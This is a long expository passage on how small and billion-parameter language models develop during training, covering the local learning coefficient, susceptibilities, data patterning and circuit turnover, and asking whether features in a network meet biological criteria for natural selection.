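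The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around a particular solution. It describes the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A low λ means the weights can move in many directions without making the predictions much worse, and in this sense the solution is simple.

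Suppose a model has one weight, u. If the loss is u², the values of u whose loss is within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is u⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on u, λ is 0. Two weights can also share one constraint. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so λ is 1/2 for the pair.

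Measuring such volumes directly is impossible in a network with millions of weights. The standard estimate, which *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses for language models, samples settings w near the trained weights w* and averages how much worse they perform:

- estimate: λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) − L(w*))
- probability of drawing w: proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the loss, n is the number of data points, β sets how much a high loss lowers a draw's probability, and γ sets how tightly the draws stay around w*.

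For the loss u² with γ at 0, the draws follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss equals that variance, so λ̂ = nβ/(2nβ) = 1/2, the correct value. For u⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ) and λ̂ is 1/4. When γ is above 0, the average loss for u² becomes 1/(2nβ + γ). *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for a related measurement. With those settings, λ̂ would be 30/360, or 0.08, for u² and 0.48 for a steeper loss of 100u². So in practice, steep directions contribute almost fully to the estimate and shallow ones only in part, and two estimates are comparable only if they use the same settings.

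### How more data can change the favoured solution

The coefficient matters because it appears in a formula for how the posterior divides its probability among solutions. The free energy of a solution is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where log is the natural logarithm. The probability of the region around the solution is proportional to e^(−F), so a lower free energy means a higher probability. The first term penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the data. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly.

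As an invented example, let solution A be simple and inaccurate, with L = 0.30 and λ = 5, and let B be complex and accurate, with L = 0.20 and λ = 25:

| Data points n | F of A | F of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 135 | A |
| 1,000 | 335 | 373 | A |
| 1,400 | 456 | 461 | A |
| 1,500 | 487 | 483 | B |
| 10,000 | 3,046 | 2,230 | B |

A is about 130 times as probable as B at 1,400 data points, but B is about 40 times as probable as A at 1,500. This kind of reversal is the theory's explanation for why learning should move in stages from simple solutions to accurate ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies a similar formula to networks that learn by trial and error, and predicts a progression from simple policies with poor results to complex ones with good results.

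The formula is a result about Bayesian learning. Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge in *Patterning* that its extension to gradient descent is a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. A Bayesian learner weighs A against B however far apart they are, while gradient descent has only one weight setting at a time and must reach B through small steps, so it might arrive late or never. The formula also compares settings of the whole network, so when A gives way to B, one complete solution replaces another, rather than one part of the network outcompeting a neighbouring part.

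### Five stages in a small language model

Much of the evidence comes from one small transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile. An earlier study estimated λ throughout training and divided the run into five stages at the turning points of the curve. As Wang, Baker and colleagues summarise them, the model learns common pairs of tokens in the first stage, up to step 900, and longer patterns in the second. Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, begin to form in the third stage. Induction heads begin to form in the fourth, from about step 9,000 to step 17,500. The earlier study did not determine what mainly changes in the fifth.

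Previous-token heads and induction heads form the induction circuit. After the text "the cat … the", the circuit finds the earlier "the" and predicts the word that followed it, "cat". An induction head uses the output of a previous-token head, and the order of the stages reflects this dependency.

Stage boundaries depend partly on the measure. The scores for how well the heads perform induction changed mostly during the fourth stage, but the connection between the two kinds of head had been strengthening gradually since about step 2,000, and began to strengthen faster near the start of that stage. A curve of λ shows only when the stages occur. Researchers needed other measurements to find out what happened in each stage, and they still don't know what happened in the last one.

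### Susceptibilities and the body plan

Wang and colleagues wanted a picture of the whole network's organisation, and built it from susceptibilities. A susceptibility connects one component, such as a head, with one token in its context:

χ = −Cov(φ, δ)

Here φ is the rise in the network's overall loss when only this component's weights vary, and δ is the loss on this token minus the overall loss. Cov is their covariance over sampled weight settings, and it is positive if φ and δ tend to be high together.

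For example, suppose a head's weights have two equally likely variations. One raises the overall loss by 0.03 and gives a δ of 0.50, while the other raises it by 0.01 and gives a δ of 0.10. The average product is 0.008 and the product of the averages is 0.006, so the covariance is 0.002 and χ is −0.002. A negative value means that the variations that raise the overall loss most also make this token harder to predict, so the head probably helps to predict it, which Wang and colleagues call expression. A positive value suggests suppression, in which the head makes the token less likely or another one more likely.

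The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues calculated them for 260,000 tokens and plotted the tokens at four checkpoints using UMAP, a method that places similar items near each other. At the end of training, the tokens form a long, thin shape that the researchers call the rainbow serpent. Most heads suppress the tokens at one end and express those at the other. This difference accounts for 95 percent of the variation.

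At step 900, tokens of different kinds are mostly mixed within the shape. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, its body thickens and separates into bands. One side holds repeated patterns that the induction circuit can predict, and the other holds word endings. The second main direction of variation accounts for 2.3 percent of the spread among induction tokens before this change and 6.4 percent after it. The circuit was already known, so its appearance on the map was a check that the method can detect a real structure.

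The map also showed a structure that nobody had described before, which the researchers call the spacing fin. It consists of spaces, line breaks and tabs that follow other such tokens, arranged roughly by how many came before. At step 9,000 these tokens form a separate cluster, which later joins the main body. The arrangement suggests that the model has learned to count consecutive spaces, but Wang and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism, and the heads involved don't form an obvious small group.

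UMAP can distort distances and create false clusters, so the researchers redrew the maps with very different settings and kept only what appeared in all of them. The fin may still depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the one used here produces unusually many separate spaces.

Three more models, with different seeds and a different order of training data, developed much the same body plan. Similar kinds of token ended up in similar places, every model grew a fin, and the susceptibility curves had similar shapes. But the induction heads differed. They were heads 6 and 7 of the second layer in the first model, head 0 in the second, head 6 in the third, and heads 1 and 3 in the fourth. The fin also separated from the body in the first two models but not in the others. Because all four models share one architecture and one source of data, the recurrence shows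 how little the random start matters but can't separate the influence of the data from that of the architecture.

### Changing the data to change what forms

If susceptibilities measure how the network's structure responds to its data, it should be possible to work backwards from a desired structure to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let dh be a small change in the weighting of the training examples, dμ the resulting change in a set of structural measurements, and χ the table of susceptibilities. Then dμ = χ dh, and the smallest data change that gives a target dμ is dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is a generalised inverse of χ.

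To test this on the induction circuit, they used token susceptibilities in the original 3-million-parameter model to identify tokens associated with it. They then trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual towards the loss, training four models for each weighting. With zero weighting, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With double or fourfold weighting, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with the normal weighting usually had one induction head, while those with the fourfold weighting often had three.

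Susceptibilities picked out the right tokens. This result is more informative than the circuit's failure to form without the tokens it predicts, which is unsurprising under any theory. The intervention was not perfectly precise, because removing these tokens also changed how the heads responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

The spacing fin also depended on the training data. When Wang and Murfet collapsed runs of spaces in the training text, the fin lost its coherent form. When they instead replaced half of the closing curly brackets with long runs of the same bracket, the model developed a new fin for brackets, ordered by position in the run.

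Their second experiment tests the free-energy formula more directly. They trained transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, using data that two algorithms fit perfectly. Nested checks whether the brackets are properly nested, while Equal-Count checks only whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which the two algorithms classify differently. Because both solutions have the same loss, their free energies under the formula differ only in the λ log n term, so raising the λ of one solution should make the other more common.

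Wang and Murfet added strings that would be properly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Both algorithms reject these strings, but adding them raised λ for Nested and left λ for Equal-Count nearly unchanged. All 100 models trained on the new data learned Equal-Count, and average accuracy on the distinguishing strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004. A different set of additions, intended to favour Nested, raised this accuracy to 0.497.

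The second set worked, but λ didn't change as Wang and Murfet had expected. They had chosen the strings to raise λ for Equal-Count, but it fell for both solutions. Because it fell more for Nested, the difference still changed in the intended direction. The results support the hypothesis that λ helps predict the outcome of gradient descent, but don't establish it, because the added strings also change the gradients at every step, and that change might explain the result without a posterior.

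Changes to the data can also matter in larger models. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) selected and ordered early training examples according to what a copying circuit needed at each point in its formation. This improved performance on held-out text, and the improvement remained after the special ordering ended and ordinary training continued to 100 billion tokens. In another comparison, the ordering improved predictions of mathematics and code but not of web text.

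### The theory at a billion parameters

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether λ and its relatives describe individual circuits in a larger model, using all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They identified a circuit of 26 components for a bracket-completion task through interventions alone. In one check, they removed the part of the activations that tracks which brackets are open, and accuracy fell from 61 to 15 percent. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58 and 63 percent.

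Ji and colleagues then measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and MLPs. One measure, the Fisher trace, describes how quickly the model's predictions change when a component's weights move slightly. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace correlated with changes in the damage from removing it, with a median rank correlation of 0.51.

Most of that agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model, not from the history of individual components. The correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers compared each component's Fisher trace with the median damage across all components. When they used a randomly chosen other component instead, it was 0.26.

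A measure closer to λ counts how many directions the data constrain. Its median correlation with changes in importance was 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those within it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component can become more important by having a larger effect along directions that were already constrained. The count then stays the same while the circuit grows, so λ may be a poor guide to when a component takes on its role.

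They also found that the usual sampling method, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the region around the trained solution. Holding the weights tightly enough to preserve the predictions made the samples reflect only the hold. The invented example with γ shows the same trade-off in one dimension. Ji and colleagues avoided this trade-off by restricting the samples to a region where predictions barely change.

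The results come from one model and mostly one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by their estimated λ gave an order similar to that from the removal experiments, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Changing heads and a stable algorithm

Circuit research tracks individual parts of a model more closely. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four tasks through the Pythia checkpoints, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they scored every connection between attention heads and MLPs by its estimated effect on the task, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

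One task was to complete the same kind of sentence about Mary and John that Ge and colleagues used. Name-mover heads copy the right name, and copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the wrong one. In models of different sizes, name-mover heads emerged after about 2 to 8 billion training tokens, when the models learned the task or just before.

After the circuits had formed, individual heads often performed their functions less strongly or stopped altogether, but other heads took over those functions and the models' accuracy did not fall. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm stays the same even though different heads carry it out. Circuit membership tended to stabilise, especially in larger models, but it sometimes shifted considerably even late in training.

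How stable a circuit looks depends on how finely it is described. A description of its algorithm, such as "find the repeated name and copy the other one", can stay true even as many of its components change. But if the circuit is described as a list of heads, a head near the cutoff of the circuit search can drop out after a tiny change in its score, just as a feature can fall below a matching threshold.

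Later work confirms that heads change roles, some kinds more than others. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) screened every head at each checkpoint of three models with about a billion parameters. Membership changed substantially among induction heads but not among heads that attend to the start of the text. Totals can hide a lot of turnover. One class grew from 37 to 44 heads as 22 left and 29 joined. *What Should Data Teach?* likewise found that the top-ranked heads changed while a circuit was forming, but the relation between the roles remained.

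Removal experiments need a comparison in which random components are removed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that removing even a handful of random components from the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, which has only 272 heads and MLPs, lowered its accuracy a lot. Removal experiments also reveal little early in training, because a model that performs at chance can't get much worse.

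### The same neurons, connected to a different head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed history so far in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten Pythia-410M models with different seeds, using sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". The models could not do the task at step 512. Median accuracy across the ten seeds was 96.9 percent by step 2,000 and 91.7 percent at the end of training.

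To find the neurons responsible, Yao and colleagues defined the agreement gap G as the average log of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong one's. They then tested groups of neurons in two ways:

- necessity = (G − G with the neurons set to their average values) / G
- sufficiency = (G − G with their values taken from the opposite sentence) / (G − G for the opposite sentence)

The opposite sentence has a plural subject if the original's is singular, and a singular subject if the original's is plural. Suppose G is 3 for a singular sentence and, with the verbs in the same order, −3 for the plural one. If averaging the neurons lowers G from 3 to 1.2, their necessity is 1.8/3, or 60 percent. If swapping in their values from the plural sentence lowers G from 3 to −0.3, their sufficiency is 3.3/6, or 55 percent. The researchers looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that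 scored at least 50 percent on both measures.

These groups tended to shrink after the models had learned the task and levelled off about halfway through training. In Pythia-1B, the decline was uneven. The group had about 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These sizes are estimates, because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. The group's core membership was much steadier than its size. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were in the earlier group, 20 were in the group at step 50,000, and 18 were in the final one.

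Meanwhile, the route from the subject to the verb changed. Early in training, two attention heads in Pythia-1B carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Later, many of the same neurons still recorded this information but sent it through a third head. By the end, 18 neurons and one head were enough to reproduce the main pathway, and this circuit also worked on other sentence forms and on sentences from Wikipedia.

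A record of heads would show two lineages ending and one beginning here, while a record of neurons would show one lineage continuing. Both records would be accurate, but test scores would show neither pattern because performance stayed high throughout.

Networks that suddenly learn a task also keep changing afterwards. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. After this jump, the networks took a median of 350 steps to complete half of their reorganisation, and between 1,250 and 1,850 steps to complete 90 percent. No two seeds ended with the same circuit, though their structures were related to some degree. These differences are compatible with the body plan that recurs across seeds, because the two studies describe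 networks at different levels of detail.

### Development without a population

An embryo is a single system whose later parts build on earlier ones, and it can develop without a population of rival embryos. Training is similar in several ways. An induction head can form only after a previous-token head, and models with different seeds develop a similar layout through different heads. Wang and Murfet compare training data with morphogens, the chemicals that guide cells towards becoming one type or another. In their experiments, changing the data prevented one structure from forming and caused another to grow.

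Knowledge of facts seems to develop in phases as well. Kendiukhov describes research in which models that continue training on new facts first form a rough, unstable circuit. The circuit's layout then settles while its computations become more efficient. New facts fit into circuits more easily when they relate to something the model has already learned.

This account doesn't require any head or feature to make copies of itself. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single loss. A function may move to another head because the new arrangement predicts text better, or because both arrangements work equally well and the weights have drifted. A learning strategy that appears and later fades, as some forms of in-context learning do, could be a temporary stage in the development of one system.

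The comparison with an embryo is imperfect because a network has no genome. An embryo follows genetic instructions shaped by natural selection, while the order of a network's development comes from its architecture, data and training procedure. A regular order doesn't rule out selection inside the network, because selection under the same conditions might produce the same result every time. But turnover among heads is not evidence for selection, since a head can take over a role without being descended from the head that performed it before.

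## What would make features a Darwinian population

Whether turnover among features or heads amounts to natural selection depends on what natural selection requires. Darwin described it for organisms, but his reasoning doesn't depend on their being alive. For half a century, biologists and philosophers have tried to state the requirements in terms that also fit genes, cells, species or customs. They agree on most of the requirements and mainly dispute whether the things selected must reproduce. This matters for features because they persist and grow, but it is far from obvious that one feature ever produces another.

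### Lewontin's conditions

The most cited formulation comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more (heritable fitness).

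A population evolves by natural selection as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin required only a correlation between parent and offspring, however inheritance works. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. So selection among features could occur without competition for limited room in the activations, and evidence of such competition would not by itself establish selection.

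Lewontin describes a test-tube experiment that meets the conditions. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and the resistant type took 2.0. In 8.2 minutes, one original molecule would become 4 and one resistant molecule about 17. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute. The experimenters knew what was being copied, how the copies differed, and under what condition the difference affected copying speed.

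Lewontin also describes a case in which he concluded that natural selection was impossible. The prevailing view in 1970 was that the first complex molecules on Earth formed without using existing molecules as templates, so they had no reproduction or heredity. Features could be in the same position if gradient descent builds each one directly from the training text.

Later authors amended the third principle. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes a population in which tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable. The next generation is taller on average even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. This change requires parents to pass the trait to their offspring, but it doesn't require fitness itself to be heritable.

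### The demand for reproduction

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith later developed the stricter standard in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He defines a Darwinian population as a collection of causally connected individuals that vary, reproduce to different extents or at different speeds because of that variation, and pass some of it on. Parents must also be a cause of their offspring's resemblance to them. Lewontin's correlation could come from shared surroundings alone, which would not meet this definition. For example, if a feature for legal citations appears at step 5,000 and a similar one at step 20,000, the second may resemble the first only because the training text is full of legal citations.

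Populations can be more or less Darwinian. A population is a better example if its offspring closely resemble their parents, if it varies a lot, and if success depends more on an individual's own properties than on luck or location. A feature that grew because the next few batches happened to suit it would do poorly on the last criterion. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) uses the ranking to distinguish how much selection can explain. In the best examples, which Godfrey-Smith calls paradigm cases, selection can explain how new traits and even new species originate, while in marginal ones it explains only why existing traits become more or less common.

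Unlike Lewontin's scheme, this one includes competition. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that reproductive competition is a core attribute of the paradigm cases. If features were found to compete, they would therefore be closer to a paradigm case, but competition couldn't make them a Darwinian population if they don't reproduce.

If features were found to compete, they would be closer to a paradigm case, but they still couldn't be a Darwinian population if they don't reproduce.

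Godfrey-Smith defines reproduction as the appearance of a new individual whose main cause is one or more particular individuals of the same broad kind. This separates reproduction from growth, where nothing new appears, and from the arrival of individuals that have no definite parents. His definition is broad enough to include strawberry plants, which send out runners that take root as new plants. Some botanists regard the result as one large plant because its parts are genetically almost identical. Godfrey-Smith replies that bacteria also divide into nearly identical cells and clearly evolve. For him, it is enough that the new strawberry plants vary, produce runners at different rates and pass on their differences.

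Godfrey-Smith doesn't require offspring to contain any of the parent's material either. A retrovirus, such as HIV, causes an infected cell to build new virus particles and contributes only the pattern. By this standard, a later feature could be the offspring of an earlier one without using any of the same weights. He has more doubts about prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold in the same way. The second protein already existed, so the prion has changed it without producing a new one.

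The resemblance between parent and offspring can also be slight. Godfrey-Smith argues that offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble random individuals from the parents' generation. Richard Dawkins holds that selection requires replicators, things that copy themselves, while other accounts require only reproduction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001).

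Suppose a feature for apostrophes is replaced by one for possessives and one for contractions. The new features are of the same kind as the old one and resemble it more than they resemble a feature for court cases. But they may be a single pattern that a larger dictionary splits into two entries. Even if they are two patterns, training on the same text might have produced both without the earlier feature. Only an experiment that removed the earlier feature during training could show whether it was a parent.

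### Selection by survival alone

Rocks provide the simplest argument against requiring reproduction. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, uses an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the tougher quartz grains survive and wash down to the beach. The grains differ in toughness, which affects how long they last, so the average toughness of those remaining rises even though no grain has offspring. Bourrat calls such things survivors and argues that selection among them is a simple form of the process that acts on organisms.

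In his first simulation, 5,000 individuals each have a fixed chance, between 0 and 0.99, of surviving each round. If these chances are spread evenly, the average is initially about 0.50. After ten rounds, we'd expect about 411 survivors with an average chance of 0.91. The population has changed greatly in the direction selection favours, but no individual has improved, and eventually all of them will be gone.

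Papale recounts a similar argument by the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard about the quaking aspen. What looks like a forest of aspens can be one tree with many trunks growing from shared roots. It can survive for thousands of years by spreading, so Bouchard counts persistence as a form of evolutionary success alongside reproduction. Papale thinks the example undermines Bouchard's argument, because if the grove adapts, it does so through trunks giving rise to similar trunks, which is reproduction in this context.

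In a thought experiment by Mathieu Charbonneau, a machine makes a population of bacteria, exposes them to a challenge, records which types did well, and uses the record to make a new population. Successful types become more common and improvements can accumulate, even though no bacterium has a parent. W. Ford Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen reach the same conclusion from holobionts (animals or plants together with their microbes). A holobiont's microbes can come from so many sources that it has too many parents to belong to any one line of descent.

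Papale therefore replaces Lewontin's principles with conditions on the population as a whole. Minimal selection needs two things: variation that affects fitness, and memory, which means that the population's make-up is correlated with its earlier make-up. Selection that builds adaptations also needs regeneration, a process that maintains the population's size.

Papale's conditions provide the best case for calling features a population under selection. The weights carry the results of earlier training forward, which provides memory, and new features appear as training proceeds, which might count as regeneration. If some property of features also affects how long they last, a network could meet all of the conditions even if no feature has a parent.

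Charbonneau's machine, however, makes more of the types that did well. Features would show the same pattern if those formed late in training were disproportionately of the kinds that survived earlier. That pattern could have another explanation, because the same text might favour both the formation and the survival of a kind of feature. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to remove some of the survivors and see whether this changed which features formed next.

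### Why sorting doesn't build

The usual reply to Bouchard and Bourrat is that sorting survivors can't produce complex adaptations. Suppose an improvement takes two changes, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per individual per round. If the first change occurs in an individual that can't reproduce, the second will take 1,000 rounds on average, and the individual will probably be gone by then. If the individual reproduces until there are 1,000 copies, the second change will occur in one of them about once a round. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls selection among survivors weak for this reason. Bourrat agrees that adaptation in such a population is nearly impossible, although luck or an enormous population could produce it. He also argues that the ability to reproduce could arise by mutation among survivors and spread.

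The reply is weaker for features than for quartz, because features can improve while they last, as some of Xu and colleagues' dictionary entries did by becoming more specific. But those changes come from gradient descent, which is directed towards a lower loss. Godfrey-Smith accepts that selection can act on variation directed towards improvement, but says that selection then explains less. Gradient descent could produce a complex, well-fitted feature without selection, so finding one in a neural network is not strong evidence of selection.

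Part of the disagreement is about words. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills more individuals of one type than another before any of them reproduce. He excludes such culling from his summary of natural selection but admits that the boundary is unclear and that he is choosing where to draw it. *Evolution, Phenotypic Selection, and the Units of Selection* (2022) goes further and argues that a unit of selection needn't be defined by heritability.

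Sorting and reproduction require different evidence, whichever terms one prefers. Showing that narrow features outlast broad ones would establish sorting but not reproduction. Applied to the idea that training selects drives inside a network, sorting could explain why an existing drive survived, but not how a complex drive was built up from simpler ones.

### The Price equation for three features

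Biologists often describe selection with an equation due to George Price, which Godfrey-Smith gives in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is a trait and Δz̄ is the change in its average. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. E_w(Δz) is the average difference in z between offspring and parent, weighted by fitness.

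To apply this to features, we need something that can play the part of numbers of individuals. One candidate is each feature's share of the total decoder norm. Let the trait be firing breadth, the percentage of tokens on which a feature is active. In this invented example, a crosscoder follows three features across two checkpoints:

| Feature | Decoder norm | Share of total (q → q′) | Fitness (w = q′/q) | Breadth (z → z′) |
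|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.50 | 8 → 9 |
| B | 0.8 → 1.4 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 1.75 | 4 → 4 |
| C | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.50 | 1 → 1 |

Weighted by share, the average breadth is 5.0 at the first checkpoint and 4.7 at the second. The equation divides the change of −0.3 as follows:

- Cov(w, z) = (0.2·8 + 0.7·4 + 0.1·1) − 5.0 = −0.5
- E_w(Δz) = 0.2·1 + 0.7·0 + 0.1·0 = 0.2

It is tempting to conclude that selection favoured narrow features by 0.5 points while the features themselves broadened by 0.2. But the equation would have balanced whatever the numbers were. Because w is q′/q, the two terms are always

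- Cov(w, z) = Σq′z − Σqz
- E_w(Δz) = Σq′z′ − Σq′z

When we add the two terms, Σq′z cancels and leaves Σq′z′ − Σqz, which is the change in the average. The equation would still hold if we replaced the norms and breadths with unrelated numbers, so a set of features satisfying it is no evidence of selection.

A covariance far from zero isn't sufficient evidence either. Godfrey-Smith points out that individuals with more of a trait may leave more offspring by accident, or because they also tend to have another trait that helps them reproduce. He therefore requires that differences in the trait be a partial cause of the differences in reproduction. In the example, B may have grown because it helped with a common prediction, not because it was broad.

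Conversely, a constant average does not prove that selection is absent. In a case Godfrey-Smith takes from Robert Brandon, wealthier individuals have more offspring and wealth is heritable, but some offspring end up poorer than their parents. The wealthy's extra offspring and this loss of wealth cancel exactly, so the next generation looks the same as the last.

A further difficulty with features is that the scale of their decoder norms is arbitrary. Multiplying C's decoders by 4 and dividing its activations by 4 would describe the network equally well, but it would raise C's norms to 1.6 and 0.8 and change the covariance from −0.5 to about +0.19. Selection would then seem to favour broad features, even though the network and crosscoder were the same. Using each feature's average contribution (its activation times its decoder norm) would avoid this, because the factors of 4 cancel.

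New features are harder to accommodate because the equation compares offspring with parents and in its basic form cannot include an individual without a parent. A feature with a share of zero at the first checkpoint would have infinite fitness. Many of the features that Ge and colleagues follow emerge around step 1,000, so an analysis that started earlier would have to either leave out their emergence or treat the tiny norms of unformed features as their ancestors.

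### What the replicator equation adds

The Price equation summarises a change that has already happened. The replicator equation makes a prediction:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where f̄ = Σⱼ xⱼfⱼ

Here xᵢ is the share of type i and fᵢ is its rate of growth. A type gains share if it grows faster than the average, f̄, and its gain is proportional to the share it already has. Each type produces only more of itself, so a type whose share starts at zero stays at zero. Over a single interval, the corresponding rule is xᵢ′ = xᵢwᵢ / Σⱼxⱼwⱼ.

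If the fitnesses in the example stay at 0.50, 1.75 and 0.50 for another interval, the rule predicts that B's share will rise from 70 to 89 percent. A later checkpoint could prove the prediction wrong. A good fit would show that features have stable growth rates that compound. The related Lotka–Volterra equations let each type's growth depend on the abundance of the others.

Compounding doesn't require reproduction, however. Savings accounts with different interest rates obey the replicator equation exactly, and so do radioactive elements with different rates of decay. Gradient descent can produce compounding as well. Suppose a feature's strength s is the product of two equal weights, a and b, and the loss is ½(1 − s)². With very small steps, each weight grows at a rate equal to the other weight times (1 − s), which gives

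ds/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − s) = 2s(1 − s)

The strength follows the same S-shaped curve as bacteria filling a flask, first growing in proportion to itself and then levelling off at 1. Here the growth involves no copying and occurs because each weight scales the other's gradient.

Shares can also make features appear to compete when they don't. Shares must add up to 1, so when B grows, the shares of A and C fall even if their norms stay the same. Any claim that one feature displaced another therefore needs evidence from absolute amounts or from an experiment.

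### The dispute over neural Darwinism

Neuroscientists have already had a version of this argument. Gerald Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies, drew on immunology to propose that the brain works by selection among groups of neurons. In Macfarlane Burnet's theory of immunity, as Lewontin describes it, the body contains many kinds of cells, each making one kind of antibody. When a foreign substance matches one of the antibodies, the cells that make it multiply. In Edelman's theory, development produces many different neuronal groups, and experience strengthens the connections of those that respond usefully.

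Francis Crick objected in 1989 that the comparison with natural selection fails, and suggested the name "neural Edelmanism" instead of "neural Darwinism". A neuronal group that responds well gets stronger connections but does not copy itself, whereas an immune cell that matches an invader divides, and its descendants make the same antibody.

*Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) applied this test to theories that had been called Darwinian. It classed most of them, including Edelman's, as selectionist but not truly Darwinian, because it found nothing in them that passed information to copies with heritable variation. The two exceptions were a theory of "selfish" synapses and William Calvin's proposal that patterns of activity replicate across the brain.

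Most of what researchers have recorded about features resembles the process in Edelman's theory. An untrained network starts with varied directions, and training strengthens some and lets others fade. This can reasonably be called selectionist if differences among the directions affect which ones last. The step missing for a Darwinian population is copying, in which an existing feature causes a second one to form that shares its particular pattern. Researchers could help test for copying by branching runs from a single checkpoint and altering a feature in only one branch.

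Edelman's theory could be right about the brain without being Darwinian. Selection without copying might also describe training well, but that description wouldn't be Darwinian either, and it would give no reason to expect adaptations to accumulate over generations of features.

### From organisms to features

The table matches the terms of evolutionary theory to features. Variation requires individuals with measurable traits, differential fitness requires counting each individual's offspring, and inheritance requires identifying parents and their offspring.

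| Term | Closest counterpart among features | How good the match is | Observation that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One feature in one network | Partial, because the number of features depends on the dictionary | Dictionaries trained from different seeds on one checkpoint find the same features |
| Trait (variation) | Firing breadth, or another measured property | Good | Features differ in the trait by more than two dictionaries for one checkpoint disagree about it |
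| Parent (inheritance) | An earlier feature that helps cause a later, similar one | No clear counterpart; the earlier feature in a lineage is the same feature continued | Removing the earlier feature during training prevents the later one, and removing a comparable feature does not |
| Offspring (inheritance) | A new feature that resembles its parent because of it | No clear counterpart; a split may be one pattern with two dictionary entries | Altering the parent in one of two branched runs alters the new feature in the same way |
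| Generation | The interval between checkpoints | No clear counterpart; researchers choose the interval | Copying events occur at steps that don't depend on which checkpoints researchers compare |
| Fitness (differential fitness) | Number of offspring features; growth and lifetime are substitutes | No clear counterpart for offspring; good for lifetime | Changing the trait experimentally changes how many offspring a feature has, or, for sorting alone, how long it lasts |

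## Competition between features and circuits

Features compete when the growth of one causes another to grow less or shrink. Godfrey-Smith treats such competition as a mark of the clearest Darwinian populations. Researchers often describe features or circuits as competing when some rise during training while others fall, but this pattern is weak evidence because both may be responding to some other change in the network. A fitted equation in which one feature's strength slows another's growth is somewhat better evidence, though the fit may be coincidental. The most direct test is to remove one feature or circuit and see whether the other grows more.

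Most of these studies use small networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can list every candidate feature before training starts.

### How a lead widens without competition

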